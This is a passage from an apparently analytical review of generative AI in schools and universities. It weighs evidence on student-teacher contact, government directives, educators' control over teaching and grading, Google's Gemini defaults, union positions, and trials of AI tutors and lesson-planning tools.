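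University staff have also noticed reduced contact. In *To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026), 13 computing instructors at nine American institutions described their AI policies, and six reported fewer students at office hours. One had also seen fewer questions on the course forum and more students arriving with code they couldn't explain. Another thought students had become solitary, and joked that they used to have to make friends to cheat.

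Shame seems to be part of the reason. Seven students in the earlier study mentioned it without being asked, and Gu and colleagues suggest that some students avoid staff because they fear revealing that they used AI. A strict ban could therefore reduce contact as well as AI use. One instructor found that students became much more open after hearing repeatedly in lectures that using AI was not itself the problem.

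The quantitative evidence for all this is weak. Both studies are small and cover a single subject in which chatbots are unusually good, and Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal. Fewer visits to a lecturer also don't necessarily mean worse contact. For example, 20 students might come to a one-hour session, 12 with small errors and eight with harder questions. If the 12 start asking a chatbot instead, attendance falls by 60%, but the other eight get seven and a half minutes each instead of three. The 12, however, may no longer meet the lecturer at all. New students often get to know staff by asking small questions, and one student pointed out that people also tell you useful things you didn't know to ask about.

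### Confiding in a chatbot

In the American survey, 42% of students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year, and 42% said the same about mental health support. Asking about friends makes it easier for students to admit to something embarrassing, but it also inflates the figures. If each student answered for themselves and five friends, and each person's use were independent, 42% would report companion use even if only about 9% of students had tried it. Friends tend to have similar habits, so the true share is probably higher than 9% but well below 42%.

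The survey also doesn't show whether these students talked to people less as a result. Some may turn to a chatbot because they already have nobody to talk to. Students who said their school used AI in many ways were far more likely to report companion use, but this doesn't mean that classroom AI leads to it. Students who are keen on AI may notice more of it at school and have friends who are keen on it too.

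Of students who chat with AI for personal reasons, 31% said they did so on a device, tool or software from their school. This includes using a school laptop, so the school may not have chosen the chatbot. Teachers are poorly prepared to help, since only 11% told Laird and colleagues that their training covered what to do if AI use seemed to be harming a student.

### Whether AI can increase contact

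Supporters of AI in schools expect it to increase this contact by doing paperwork and leaving teachers more time to talk to pupils. In the same survey, 55% of teachers agreed that AI gives them more time to interact directly with students. The share was 74% among teachers who used AI in the most ways and 33% among those who used it in the fewest, though teachers who find AI helpful will naturally use it more.

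Teachers who save time with AI don't necessarily spend it with students. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a field study of an AI lesson planner in low-resource schools, found that teachers saved about two hours a week on planning. They had often done this planning at home after school, so part of the gain was probably time with their families, which benefits teachers but doesn't give pupils more attention. Even if a teacher divided both hours equally among 150 pupils, each would get 48 seconds a week. No trial seems to have measured whether teachers spend the saved time with students.

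The claim that AI helps shy students has better support. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reports an experiment in which computing students had one session with what they believed was a human tutor and one with what they believed was an AI. The same human tutor gave the feedback in both. Believing the tutor was human could make students feel connected and work harder, but it could also make them feel they shouldn't make mistakes or ask too many questions. Shy students may therefore ask a chatbot questions they wouldn't ask a lecturer. The experiment doesn't show whether they would speak up more in class afterwards.

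A field experiment with 759 American MBA students tested this by counting how often they spoke in class. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave each student a voice-based AI partner before two of ten class discussions, chosen at random. The student took a position on a business case and the AI argued the other side. Teaching assistants, who didn't know which students had used the AI, recorded every contribution and noted which ones the instructor had demanded.

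Using the AI partner did not affect the discussion that students had prepared for. After a second conversation of at least ten minutes, however, students made about 0.23 more voluntary contributions in each later session, or 31% of the average of 0.73. A first conversation brought no such gain, and students spoke less in the session after it. The 31% applies to students who had the longer conversations because of the assignment. A second assignment, whether or not the student completed it, had about half that effect. Students who used the partner later in the course also reported slightly more comfort speaking up, but no more motivation.

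This is the best direct evidence that AI practice can lead to more talk between people, but it can't show whether the class as a whole talked more. The experiment compared students with their own classmates, in sections of 72 to 77 students with a fixed amount of time, so one student's extra comment may have taken another's turn. Every student also got the AI partner twice, so no group went without it. Wang and colleagues add that they couldn't compare the AI partner with practising with another student, which would also have created contact.

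### What governments say about human contact

When the U.S. Department of Education sought comments on its grant priority for AI, many commenters stressed the importance of connection between students and educators. They argued that AI would increase screen time and leave less time for interaction with teachers. Some said that children already spend 7.5 hours a day on screens outside school activities. The department agreed that these connections were important but made no changes in response, saying that families and educators were best placed to weigh AI's benefits against students' well-being.

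The department responded differently to commenters who said that AI would make administration more efficient and free resources for student engagement. It added "the use of AI technology to improve program outcomes" to the projects it may fund. Leaving families to manage students' contact with teachers and classmates is also difficult in practice, because a parent can limit a phone at home but rarely knows how much of a lesson is spent talking and how much on screens. The department could have asked applicants to report how lesson time is divided.

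The US Department of Education returned to screen time in a letter dated 20 August 2026 from Kirsten Baesler, the assistant secretary for elementary and secondary education. According to THE Journal's *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time* (2026), Baesler wants schools to distinguish recreational technology from educational technology, and to judge the latter by whether it measurably improves teaching, learning and student outcomes. Ellerson Ng's *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding. The letter came after lawmakers from both parties in more than a dozen states had supported limits on pupils' screen time at school, though Education Week reported that only a handful of these measures became law.

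Baesler is right that minutes of screen time are a crude measure. A pupil can spend an hour on paper worksheets without speaking to anyone, while two pupils sharing a laptop may talk the whole time. But evaluations based on measurable outcomes will detect a loss of contact only if schools measure contact, and most measure test scores. An AI tutor that raised scores slightly could easily pass such an evaluation even if it replaced half of a class's discussions.

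Australia's framework covers the subject only in general terms. Under Clause 2.1, schools should use generative AI in ways that don't harm anyone's well-being or safety, but the clause doesn't mention emotional attachment. The Chinese Ministry of Education states an equally general principle, that training is the foundation and technology is a tool.

England's product standards are much more specific. The Department for Education expects products for learners to avoid starting conversations about emotionally sensitive topics, and to direct a distressed pupil to teachers, family, friends or a crisis service. Products should not try to build personal relationships with users or write phrases like "No one else will understand". They should also avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, and phrases such as "I think". Role play is an exception if it has a time limit and a teaching purpose,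 so a debating partner like the one in the MBA experiment could probably qualify.

In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit* (January 2026), Phillipson justified these rules by arguing that AI that mimics human social cues can lead children to trust it and disclose too much. She said the government had consulted more than 1,000 young people, who valued personal attention from teachers and time with friends and wanted AI to support both.

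Under the standards, products should also suggest "asking a classmate or teacher" for help. This reminder is sensible and easy to include, though a pupil who is too embarrassed to approach her teacher may well ignore it. Products should also have time limits that pupils can't bypass and alert the school's safeguarding lead to signs of emotional dependence. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools already in schools would not meet the new standards.

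The standards cover only products for education, so even full compliance would not affect companion apps. According to the law firm CMS, critics worry that a British ban aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots could miss general companion apps that encourage emotional dependence. CMS also notes that Britain's Online Safety Act may not cover apps such as Replika, where people talk only to an AI companion, because it applies to chatbots that let users interact with one another or that search more than one website or database.

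## Educators' control over teaching and grading

Educator autonomy is teachers' power to decide what to teach, how to teach it and how to grade it. Reminding students to ask a teacher for help is more useful when teachers have this power, but they can lose much of it even if no one orders them to follow an AI system.

### How control shrinks without an order

Suppose a school buys a planning tool that produces a finished lesson each morning. A teacher is free to use the lesson without preparation or spend 40 minutes replacing it, and in September she often replaces it. By spring, the head teacher has noticed that planning takes less time and has given her an extra duty, so she no longer has time to replace the lessons.

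The same thing can happen with grades, because a suggested mark takes one click to accept and several minutes to check. Teachers lose some choices even earlier if their district buys one tool for every school, because they can't swap it for one that suits their subject.

Records of how teachers use AI can add to the pressure to accept the marks it suggests. If most teachers in a department change 3% of these marks and one changes 30%, that teacher looks slow or difficult on a manager's dashboard, even though she may be the only one reading the essays closely.

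Teachers may also get worse at planning through lack of practice, much as the Polish doctors did at spotting growths. A new teacher who has never planned a unit of work has little basis for judging an AI plan. Nobody seems to have measured this loss of skill in teachers.

### Whether educators follow AI suggestions

The best evidence on grading comes from Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers looked at a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were correct. The mark was deliberately wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

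When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. The reported 22% larger gap for AI is based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, though the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no reliable difference.

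The size of the error that remained under both labels is at least as worrying. The original mark was three points too low, and even when it was labelled as a colleague's, teachers who had the answer key were still off by almost 1.5 points.

Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that the teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague but still deferred to its harsh grading mistakes. Younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers deferred most, and a school might well choose such teachers to supervise its AI. But this was a single exercise in an online survey, and no real pupil's grade depended on it.

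The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the incorrect suggestions when a correction took extra work.

Outside such experiments, the share of AI output that people change varies enormously.

| Study | Who reviewed the AI's work | Share they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Users of an Australian exam-practice platform | 2.9% of marked answers |
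| Lu and colleagues | Teaching assistants on an American economics course | 11.3% of judgments |
| *CoGrader* | Instructors grading project reports in a study | 64% of scores and comments |

The lowest figure, from *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is the hardest to interpret. Users overrode 92 of 3,166 marks, but it is unclear from the logs whether they agreed with the rest or never looked at them. In *CoGrader* (2025), all the instructors said they had reviewed nearly every suggested comment, but they were taking part in a study of how they graded, which probably made them more careful than usual.

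*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test. Eleven teaching assistants gave feedback on essays by 354 students, and on each assignment they received AI suggestions for a random half of the students. The tool checked each essay against every item in a detailed marking guide and drafted a comment, but the assistants had to fill in the final score and comment boxes themselves. Most said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's suggestions.

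The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgments and changed about 11%. An expert who independently marked 60 of the essays agreed with the AI 84.6% of the time, and so would have changed about 15%. This suggests that the assistants caught most of the AI's mistakes but not all, though the comparison is rough because the assistants also disagreed with each other. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the expert only about one percentage point more often than GPT-4o, the model used in the trial.

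Students who received the AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better, by about half a standard deviation, but did no better on a later test. The assistants saved no time.

### One hundred and twenty essays

The expert in that study spent more than 13 hours on 60 essays, or about 13 minutes each. A teacher with four classes of 30 students who reviewed 120 suggested marks with the same care would need 26 hours. A shorter marking guide would reduce that time, but the Michigan assistants' experience suggests that seeing the AI's proposed marks would not.

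In the OECD's 2018 survey, lower secondary teachers spent between four and five hours a week on marking on average. A teacher who has five hours a week and must return 120 essays in two weeks has ten hours to mark them, assuming no other class hands anything in. She can review 46 essays properly and accept the other 74 unread, or spend five minutes on each. Accepting all 120 at ten seconds each would take 20 minutes.

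If 18 of the suggested marks are wrong enough to matter and she picks her 46 essays at random, she will find about seven of the errors and miss about eleven.

Some tools help teachers choose which grades to check. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a product for handwritten science and mathematics work that labels each suggested grade as high, medium or low confidence. Teachers can require manual confirmation, hide the AI's grade, or rely entirely on the AI's grade for homework. Hiding the grade until teachers have chosen their own is probably the best setting, because they can't defer to a grade they haven't seen.

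If a similar tool flagged 30 of the 120 essays as doubtful, she could review those in six and a half hours and use the remaining time to check 16 of the other 90. If nine of those 90 marks were wrong, she would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one. But finding one would give her good reason to distrust the marks on the 74 essays she hadn't read, and reading those would take another 16 hours. Her check protects the pupils if the school lets her return the essays late or stop using the tool, but otherwise she has to sign marks she suspects are wrong.

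### What the directives promise teachers

Australia's framework contains the most promises about educators' control. In clause 1.3, the National AI in Schools Taskforce wants schools to respect teachers as the subject matter experts in the classroom. Clause 2.3 covers workers' rights, including autonomy and dignity. Under clause 5.1, "teachers and school leaders" keep control of decisions and remain accountable for them. Members of the school community should also have opportunities to question a tool and any decision based on it. However, the framework doesn't specify who decides if a teacher and principal disagree, and being able to question a tool doesn't mean a teacher can refuse to use it.

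The Philippine order requires strict human oversight of any AI used in grading, admissions, scholarships or discipline, according to Manila Bulletin's editorial *AI is a tool, not a teacher* (2026), which uses its title to summarize the order's central principle. China's guide forbids replacing human-led teaching with AI. This keeps a teacher present, but she could still spend the lesson following a plan written by software.

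Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that in Russia the teacher always makes the final decision and is responsible for the consequences of using AI. The U.S. Department of Education's principle that educators should lead the use of AI is looser, because "educators" can include the administrators who buy it.

None of these passages gives teachers time to check AI output or the power to refuse it, and they need both to oversee it. A teacher who can't refuse a tool may have to correct the same kind of mistake every week, and she won't know when to refuse one unless she has time to check its output. If she has neither, the duty to oversee AI mainly makes her the person for parents to blame when it goes wrong.

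Schools need someone to answer for a grade, and few parents would want that to be a software company. But responsibility should follow control, so a head teacher who chooses the tool and sets the deadline should have to show that the deadline left enough time for review. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes one of the Greek study's researchers as saying that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". A ministry could test it cheaply by planting a few wrong marks and counting how many of them teachers correct.

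### The choice of model sets the standard

AI graders can rank essays equally well and still differ greatly in how strict they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Choosing a model therefore also means choosing how hard it is to get a good grade, and teachers in a large school system are unlikely to make that choice.

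The grading standard can also change after the purchase. Upgrading to a newer version of the same model moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. The study recommends staying on one version and regularly rescoring a set of human-marked essays. A check with 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. A district could easily run such a check, but it can't keep using a version that the provider withdraws, and one version became unavailable during the study.

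### Google's switch

Suppliers also shape classrooms through default settings. In August 2026 Google opened its Gemini chatbot to pupils of all ages in Classroom, its platform for setting and collecting schoolwork. At schools that had already enabled Gemini, the feature was on by default, and pupils saw starter prompts for their particular assignment. A teacher who set an essay could find that Google was offering pupils help with it. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that schools were unprepared for the change.

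On 3 November, Google announced new school controls that will reverse the default (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*). Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be off for pupils' accounts until an administrator turns them on (Kitson, 2026, *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default*). Schools will not be able to offer Search without its AI features. The change will start in the United States and then apply worldwide. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, expects it early in 2027, but Google told the news agency AFP that it had not set a date.

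Google's new controls give schools more choice over its chatbot, which they now have to opt in to, but not over Search, despite Google's claim of "more choice, not less". New York City's schools have already turned off Gemini and Google's AI search mode on pupils' Chromebooks and have asked Google to remove the AI summaries from ordinary results. Under the new policy, they could either accept those summaries or lose Search. Mayor Zohran Mamdani accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into schools.

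A school can switch to another search engine much more easily than it can replace Classroom or its laptops, so "force" is a little strong. But schools will make that decision under pressure from Google, whose Classroom platform has more than 150 million student users, according to two US senators. Administrators also make the decision for the whole school, so a history teacher who wants her pupils to find and compare sources without an AI summary at the top of the page can't choose that for her own class. A ministry could protect that choice by requiring suppliers to let schools turn off AI features separately from the rest of a product.

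### The quality and sameness of AI-made lessons

Lesson plans made with AI can be as good as the ones teachers write themselves, at least when teachers stay involved. In a 2024 trial in England for the Education Endowment Foundation, some science teachers prepared lessons using ChatGPT and a guide to it, while others worked without AI. A panel that didn't know which materials were made with ChatGPT found no noticeable difference in quality.

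Unedited chatbot lesson plans look weaker. In 2025 Torrey Trust, Robert Maloy and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst examined 311 civics lesson plans from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. About 90% of the activities called only for basic thinking, such as recalling facts. The contrast with the English trial suggests that the teacher's own work on a plan matters, though the models are now old and many textbook lessons may be no better.

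Sameness is harder to see, because each lesson plan may be fine on its own. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated short stories higher when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were more alike. Lesson plans could follow the same pattern. No study seems to have compared AI-made lessons across many schools, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some sameness is useful, since a pupil who changes schools benefits if both teach fractions similarly.

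### AI in the evaluation of teachers

The U.S. Department of Education's 2026 grant priority also lets applicants seek money to use AI in teacher evaluation. This is in some tension with the principle that educators should lead, because the software then assesses the teachers.

If a tool scores recordings of lessons partly by how much pupils talk, a teacher whose pay or contract depends on the score has a reason to hold a discussion even on a day when the class needs quiet practice. The designers of the score then influence her lesson plan, even though she still does the planning.

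The same technology can help when only the teacher sees the results. In a randomised trial published in 2023, Dorottya Demszky and colleagues sent volunteer instructors on an online coding course private automated feedback on how often they built on students' ideas, and the instructors did so about 13% more. The feedback probably worked partly because the instructors had no reason to fear it, and the trial is weak evidence about the effects of scores that go to an employer.

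Teachers could encounter AI-assisted grading before they qualify. Australia requires every trainee teacher to pass a performance assessment in their final year, and Ersozlu et al. have studied using AI to help assessors.

### The unions' case and the reply

American unions disagree about how far to resist AI. The National Education Association (NEA), which has three million members, supports educator-led use of AI. In *ED-2025-OS-0118; Proposed Priority and Definitions* (2025), the NEA asked the government to require that educators be meaningfully involved in designing, using and evaluating funded projects. It also wanted evidence before any wide rollout, a ban on constantly monitoring staff without their consent, and a rule that AI can't be the sole factor in evaluating a teacher. A principal could comply with that last rule by adding a short visit to an AI score, even if the score decides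 the outcome.

The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which represents 117,000 educators, goes much further in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit*, calling for a moratorium on all generative AI products that pupils use in schools. A local union in Somerville wants an immediate pause on generative AI and agents, including use by staff, until it has agreed contract terms on autonomy, work and data. The association also argues that state law obliges employers to bargain over AI.

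The toolkit's sample information request is probably its most practical part. Local unions can use it to ask an employer for its AI policies and a list of every AI program it uses or plans to use. They can also ask what work each program does, what data it collects and which employees now do that work. Teachers could then object before a tool becomes routine, and a contract could give them time and the power to refuse, which the directives do not provide.

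The case for a moratorium is weaker. The Massachusetts union wants to keep AI out of public education until people "fully understand" its risks, but no technology is likely to meet that standard. A ban also protects the profession's control while taking the choice away from teachers who want to use AI with their classes.

Supporters reply that AI relieves overwork. Educators Technology's *Best AI Grading Tools for Teachers in 2026* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which weekly AI users said they saved 5.9 hours a week. New teachers may benefit most. In the American tutoring trial described earlier, pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained the most, and the Michigan assistants said AI caught mistakes they had missed and helped them understand the marking guide.

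The Somerville union fears that faster work will lead to larger workloads. If a school used the time saved to give the teacher with 120 essays a fifth class, she would have 150 essays, and reviewing them properly would take 32.5 hours instead of 26. Whether AI reduces teachers' workloads therefore depends partly on who controls the time it saves, which is a normal subject for bargaining.

### Lecturers and academic freedom

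University lecturers have a stronger claim than school teachers to control their teaching. UNESCO's 1997 recommendation on lecturers' status gives them "the right to teach without any interference", subject to professional principles, although it doesn't bind governments. If a university told a philosopher to build her seminar around a chatbot, she could object on grounds that few school teachers could use.

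Educators' control over grades is less secure than their control over teaching. In 1989 an American appeals court ruled in *Parate v. Isibor* that a public university could not force a professor to change a student's grade, but could change the grade itself. In 2001 another appeals court gave professors even less protection in *Brown v. Armenti*. American universities could therefore probably use grades assigned by AI without violating professors' constitutional rights, though contracts and internal rules may prevent this.

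Universities are exploring AI marking to relieve busy academics, but research has found the tools unreliable, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). The University of Cambridge describes a study of essays from three British universities in which AI marks clustered towards the middle. When a human had marked an essay at 75, every AI system gave it a mark several points lower on average. A first-class mark usually starts at 70, so a lecturer who accepted the AI's mark might deny a student a first. This clustering is compatible with AI marking higher than humans overall, because pulling marks towards the middle raises the average if most of the essays are weak. AI marking may also be harsher on some groups of students than others, as with school essays.

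Academic freedom covers individual teaching better than purchasing decisions. In a survey of about 500 members that the American Association of University Professors published in 2025, 71% said administrators overwhelmingly led decisions about AI. A lecturer may be free to ignore the chatbot her university has licensed, but she can't easily avoid AI features in the system she must use to collect essays and return marks.

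Teaching assistants and hourly paid lecturers do much of the marking but have the least protection. Suppose a university pays a marker for 20 minutes per essay, then cuts this to 10 because AI now suggests the marks. If a careful review takes 13 minutes, she has to work three minutes unpaid on every essay or accept some marks without checking them. She is also unlikely to complain if she is on a short-term contract.

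## The benefits that governments set against the concerns

Governments mainly hope for five benefits from generative AI in education: tutoring suited to each student, less paperwork for teachers, support for disabled and struggling students, readiness for work, and national competitiveness. The U.S. Department of Education's *Proposed Priority and Definitions* (2025), a draft grant priority, includes all five. Other governments differ in which benefits they stress. Australia's framework mentions better teaching and less administrative work, and China's ministry hopes for technological self-reliance.

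| Claimed benefit | What would have to be true | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tutoring | Students use the tutor to learn, and learn more than from whatever it replaces | Measured, with mixed results |
| Less paperwork | AI saves more time than teachers spend checking it, and schools don't fill the gap with new duties | Measured for lesson planning, mostly inferred for other tasks |
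| Support for disabled and struggling students | Students can operate the tool, and it helps with their particular difficulty | Measured for pupils behind in mathematics, mostly inferred for disabled students |
| Readiness for work | What students learn about AI lasts until they have jobs, and employers value it | A forecast |
| National competitiveness | The country gains more than its rivals do | A political aim |

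### Extra lessons in Nigeria

One of the largest reported gains comes from the World Bank's after-school trial in Nigeria, mentioned earlier. Pupils aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions over six weeks (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied the first prompt and walked around the room to keep them on task.

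On a final test covering English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.31 SD higher than those who didn't. The gain in English alone was about 0.24 SD. On the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work, the gain was 0.21 SD. That is encouraging, because the schools ran this exam independently of the programme.

The comparison group got no extra lessons, though, while the programme offered 18 additional hours of English with a teacher in the room. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than the extra teaching. If a teacher with a textbook could have raised English scores by 0.15 SD in the same sessions, the chatbot would account for only 0.09 of the 0.24. An earlier after-school programme in India, which used adaptive software without generative AI, raised Hindi scores by 0.23 SD in four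 and a half months.

Many pupils also missed the final test. About 64% of those with a place took it, compared with 50% of those without. The effect stayed positive when the researchers adjusted for this, but it fell to 0.16 SD when they left out the largest school, which had a third of the sample. The programme probably looked less effective than it was because some pupils in the comparison group got into the sessions and many participants had trouble creating accounts.

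De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations. A gain of 2.2 would move an average pupil ahead of almost 99% of her peers. The projection assumes that pupils would learn as much in the seventy-second session as in the twelfth, which a six-week trial can't show.

### AI tutors compared with human teaching

Harvard's physics trial is a better test of the AI itself, because its comparison group had a good lesson on the same material. In a paper published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 undergraduates one lesson in an active-learning class and another at home with an AI tutor, in random order. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and typically spent 49 minutes on it, compared with 60 in class. But the trial covered only two lessons, and the researchers tested students straight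 afterwards. They had also built the tutor for that course and given it worked solutions, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots.

A trial by Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, compared AI with human tutors among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025). Pupils who got a question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others Google's LearnLM model drafted them for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.

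After a chat with LearnLM, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so the two may be equally good. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) notes that the platform presented every tutor as human. Pupils who know they are talking to software may make less effort.

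The human tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change. When they stepped in, they most often changed the pace, because pupils got frustrated when the model kept asking questions. The trial therefore supports giving AI to tutors more than replacing tutors with AI. In *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), Eedi Labs registered a follow-up with about 1,200 pupils and an independent standardised test, but human tutors supervise the AI in that trial too.

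*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and concluded that AI and human tutors brought equivalent gains on the GRE, meaning gains that differed by less than 0.25 SD. That margin is about as large as the whole gain in English in Nigeria. The study also excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching browser tabs. This makes the comparison between tutors cleaner, but schools can't exclude pupils who don't try.

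### AI tutors compared with ordinary study

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which pupils at English secondary schools revised science for about 30 minutes a week over four weeks. Half were assigned to Medly, an AI tutoring platform, and the rest could use anything else, including other software. The Medly group averaged 13.95 out of 35 on the final test and the others averaged 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

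Both groups were supposed to revise for the same time, so extra time is less likely to explain the result than it was in Nigeria. But 31% of the pupils missed the final test, and an AI system marked it before teachers checked the marks. Medly also uses AI to mark pupils' written answers, so its users may have learned to write what an AI marker rewards. Teachers might not have corrected this, given how readily the Greek teachers deferred to suggested marks.

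*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in which Google and its partner Fab AI put the Gemini chatbot into normal mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. The trial involved 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, on tests that an outside firm wrote and ran.

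That gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The margin of error is wide, from the 51st percentile to about the 69th. The Gemini classes also had tablets or computers and worked in pairs on specially prepared lessons, so the chatbot wasn't the only difference.

The longest trial found a much smaller effect. Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The others continued their usual remedial work, which often included software without a chatbot. Khan Academy and Khanmigo together raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy alone.

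Most pupils hardly used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. The typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Khan Academy's leaders called it "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 the organisation redesigned it to start automatically.

Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations (SD), each 0.1 SD gain costs $1,000, compared with roughly $20 for the programme. However, the $20 excludes the cost of the staff who already ran the sessions, and the low cost is an equally good argument for practice software without a chatbot.

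AI access can also do harm. Before offering an AI study assistant to all 40,000 students, the University of Maryland tested it with 2,379 undergraduates. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that students whose instructors were randomly assigned to add it got final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower than students taking the same course without it. Across all courses the loss was 0.29 SD, though this estimate is less certain statistically. Participation on the course website fell by 0.90 SD. If instructors gave marks for participation, part of the fall in grades may reflect missed tasks rather than weaker knowledge, but the drop in participation is itself a poor result for a tutor.

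| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison group | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | 759 pupils tested | 6 weeks | No extra lessons | +0.31 SD overall, +0.24 in English |
| Harvard, physics | 194 undergraduates | 2 lessons | Active-learning class | About twice the gain |
| Google and Eedi, mathematics | 165 pupils | May–June 2025 | Human tutors | +5.5 percentage points, possibly zero |
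| Medly, science | 644 pupils tested | 4 weeks | Equal time on ordinary revision | +0.33 SD |
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | 1,763 pupils | 8 weeks | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Khanmigo, mathematics | 1,100–1,600 pupils per term | 2 school years | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Maryland, many subjects | 2,379 undergraduates | 1 semester | Same or similar courses without the tutor | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |

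None of these trials shows how much of the gain comes from personalisation, which is what governments most often promise. A trial in Taiwan comes closer. All 770 high school students had the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course, but for some of them software also chose each exercise based on how they had been working. According to AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, these students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the rest on a handwritten exam without AI. They had no extra teaching time but chose to spend longer on the exercises.

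Reports often convert such effects into months or years of learning, which can make similar gains look very different. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor in Arizona. The sponsor equated a gain of 0.11 SD with three extra months of learning. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be about seven months. Google put it at 1.2 to 1.7 years because it compared the gain with typical progress in poorer countries, where pupils learn less in a year.

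### Teachers' hours

The 2024 lesson-planning trial in England, in which a panel found no difference in quality, involved 259 science teachers at 68 schools, some of whom had ChatGPT for ten weeks. Those with ChatGPT saved 25 minutes a week, or 31% of the time spent preparing the lessons in the trial, according to a November 2026 review of 52 causal studies of AI in education by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University.

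Over a 39-week school year, that comes to about 16 hours. The saving is worth having, but it is less than 1% of the working time of a teacher who works 50 hours a week. Gallup's figure of 5.9 hours a week is about 14 times the weekly saving here. It covers many more tasks, but weekly AI users estimated it themselves, so a ministry that planned staffing around it could be badly wrong.

Newer trials have mostly found that AI changes the amount of work done without changing the time it takes. The Michigan teaching assistants gave nearly twice as much feedback with AI but saved no time. In another 2026 trial in the review, 11 assistants on a machine-learning course could use AI drafts of their comments. They commented more often and wrote more, but spent about as long on each character as before, so their total time probably didn't fall.

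In an eight-week trial with 874 American teachers, AI summaries of pupils' work led the pupils to start and finish more assignments, although the teachers' recorded behaviour on the platform didn't change. The pupils' scores on those assignments were no better.

Saving teachers effort can also have drawbacks for pupils. In a trial in Turkey, 193 teachers either had an AI assistant for a semester or worked as usual. Those who had it mainly used it to generate teaching materials, which they changed very little. Their pupils became less motivated and somewhat less confident, though nobody had told them about the AI. Exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among pupils of weaker teachers.

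None of these trials measured the time spent on attendance records, letters to parents or government forms, which are what most people mean by paperwork. AI may well save more time on these tasks, since a routine letter needs less judgment than a lesson. A ministry could also save time without any software by shortening its own forms.

### Disabled and struggling students

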